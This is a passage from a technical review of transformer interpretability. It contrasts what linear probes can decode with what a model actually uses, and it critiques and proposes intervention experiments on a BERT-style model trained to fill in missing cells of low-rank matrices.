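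A model can also use a direction that a probe might miss. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a direction in an image-and-text model that had a very large effect on the model's behaviour but separated two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe on the whole hidden state reached 100%.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied image transformers trained to count objects. The tokens covering the objects strongly affected the answer in the middle layers, where the count was hard to decode from them. In the last layer the count was easy to decode from these tokens, but changing them had no effect on the answer. Such networks usually take their answer from one separate token, in which case nothing in the last layer's object tokens could reach the output.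 The matrix BERT has a similar limit, because each cell's final hidden state determines only that cell's own output, so by design the model doesn't use anything a probe finds there about other cells.

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how sensitive four language models are to small movements in each direction of their hidden states. A median of 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the total, accounted for most of the sensitivity, and these directions varied with the text. The models were only 38% more sensitive to movement along probe directions for 50 concepts than along random directions, but 90% more sensitive to movement along the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved their control over the output by 17% to 118% and reduced their accuracy by about 3%.

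These findings fit the ridge formula. As λ grows, a probe's direction turns toward the covariance between the hidden states and the target, which for two classes is the difference between their averages. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three concepts in three models and also found that the best direction for changing the output was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for prediction was. But a stronger penalty does not always help, and on Llama the interchange worked less well again once λ became too large.

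The model may also use only part of a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe for true and false statements whose direction does affect the answers of Gemma-2-9B. They split the direction into features with a sparse autoencoder and deleted 16 features at a time. Deleting the 16 best aligned with the probe's weights reversed 6.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting the 16 that contributed most to the probe's output, which also depends on how active the features are, reversed 17.6%. Deleting random features reversed about 1%. A feature can align well with the probe's weights but rarely be active, so the weights alone are misleading.

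### Interventions on the matrix BERT

Gopalani and colleagues disabled attention in their trained 4-layer model by giving every cell the same attention weight, 1/49, in all heads. The error on missing cells rose from 0.0128 to 0.2183, almost the 0.222 that comes from always answering 0. The error on visible cells rose from 0.00009 to 0.0037, which is still small.

Uniform attention may harm the model partly by producing hidden states that did not occur in training. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a gentler alternative, replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs. They also warn that heads can be redundant. If two heads do the same job, disabling either one has little effect, and the job's importance shows only when both are disabled.

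Gopalani and colleagues reduced this problem by disabling heads in groups. The starting errors differ because each test used new matrices.

| Heads with uniform attention | Number of heads | Error on missing cells before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row heads active mainly in rows with missing cells | 3 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Heads that attend mostly to the cell itself | 2 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Heads that follow the longest visible column | 3 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
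| Layer 1 heads that attend mostly to the middle row | 6 | 0.016 | 0.104 |
| Heads that skip missing cells, mostly column heads | 9 | 0.014 | 0.189 |

Without the three row heads, the model still had an R² of about 0.89 on missing cells. Row contents may still matter, because two of the nine heads in the last group also attend to the visible cells of incomplete rows. The largest effect came from the largest group, so the table does not show that columns matter more than rows.

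Shuffling the 49 positional embeddings raised the error on missing cells to 0.5687, more than twice the error of always answering 0. The shuffled model still fills in missing cells, but it uses the wrong cells to do so. If its answers were unrelated to the true values, their average square would be about 0.35, compared with 0.22 for real entries. The error on visible cells, which the model only has to copy, was still only 0.00024.

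In the third experiment, Gopalani and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a matrix X and recorded the output of every attention layer. Then they ran it on −X, with the same cells missing, and replaced every attention output with the recorded one. At the missing cells, the model predicted values as if its input had been X, with an error of 0.014 against X and 0.81 against −X.

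This result follows from the design of the network, though they took it as evidence that attention causes the answers at missing cells. A missing cell starts with the same vector in both runs, because the missing-cell token and the position are the same for X and −X. Each layer then adds an attention output, which the patch sets to its value from the X run, and a feedforward output, which depends only on the cell's own vector. The cell's hidden state at every layer, and therefore its answer, is the same as in the X run. Any transformer of this kind, trained or untrained, would repeat its answer for X. Patching a single layer or head would have been informative, because the outcome would depend on what that component carries.

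The other two results depend on training, but they would hold for almost any model that had learned the task, because filling in a missing cell requires information from other cells and some way to tell which cells share its row and column. None of the three experiments changes the directions that the row-contents probe found, and each is compatible with a model that collects the row in one token and then never uses that information.

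### An experiment on the row directions

Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds still requires an interchange intervention along the probe's own directions, run on the same version of the model as the probe. The interventions so far used a different version from the one probed.

Let X = UVᵀ be a rank-2 matrix with a missing cell in row i and column j. Replacing U_i with new factor values U′_i gives a source matrix with the same missing cells and the same values in every other row. The source has rank at most 2, and the correct value of the missing cell changes from U_i·V_j to U′_i·V_j. In the 3 by 3 example, replacing the visible part of row 3, (−2, 4), with (−1, 2) changes the correct answer from −6 to −3.

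Run the model on both matrices and take the hidden state of the missing cell at layer 3 or 4, where the row is easiest to decode. If W holds the probe's seven weight vectors as columns, the edit is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base), with P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

This replaces the cell's values along the probe's directions with the source's values and leaves everything else unchanged. The rest of the model then runs normally. If it uses the row contents that the probe found, its answer should move from −6 toward −3, and its answers for the other rows should stay the same.

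Three comparisons would make the outcome interpretable:

- **Swapping the whole hidden state** gives the largest effect to expect from that cell and layer. If the answer doesn't move even then, the information that matters is elsewhere, and a null result along the probe's directions means little.
- **Swapping seven random directions** with similar variance shows how much any edit of that size changes the answer.
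- **Swapping everything except the probe's directions** tests for other copies. If the answer moves to −3 in this case and stays at −6 when only the probe's directions change, the row is decodable there but the model uses something else.

Other cells in the row may hold copies of its contents, and later attention could restore the old row from them. If the effect of the edit fades, one could edit all seven cells of the row, or edit at several consecutive layers. The probe should be a ridge probe, with λ chosen on matrices not used in the final test. Because the entries are uncorrelated across random low-rank matrices, a least-squares row probe with enough examples should not lean toward the direction that holds the model's answer. This avoids the mixture that Kumar and colleagues described.

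The matrix task allows a stricter test than the similar edits to the Sudoku and Othello transformers because the correct new answer is a specific number, so one can measure how far the output moves toward it. Repeating the interchange at checkpoints around the drop in loss, with a refitted probe each time, would show whether the model starts using the row directions as soon as a probe can decode them or only later.
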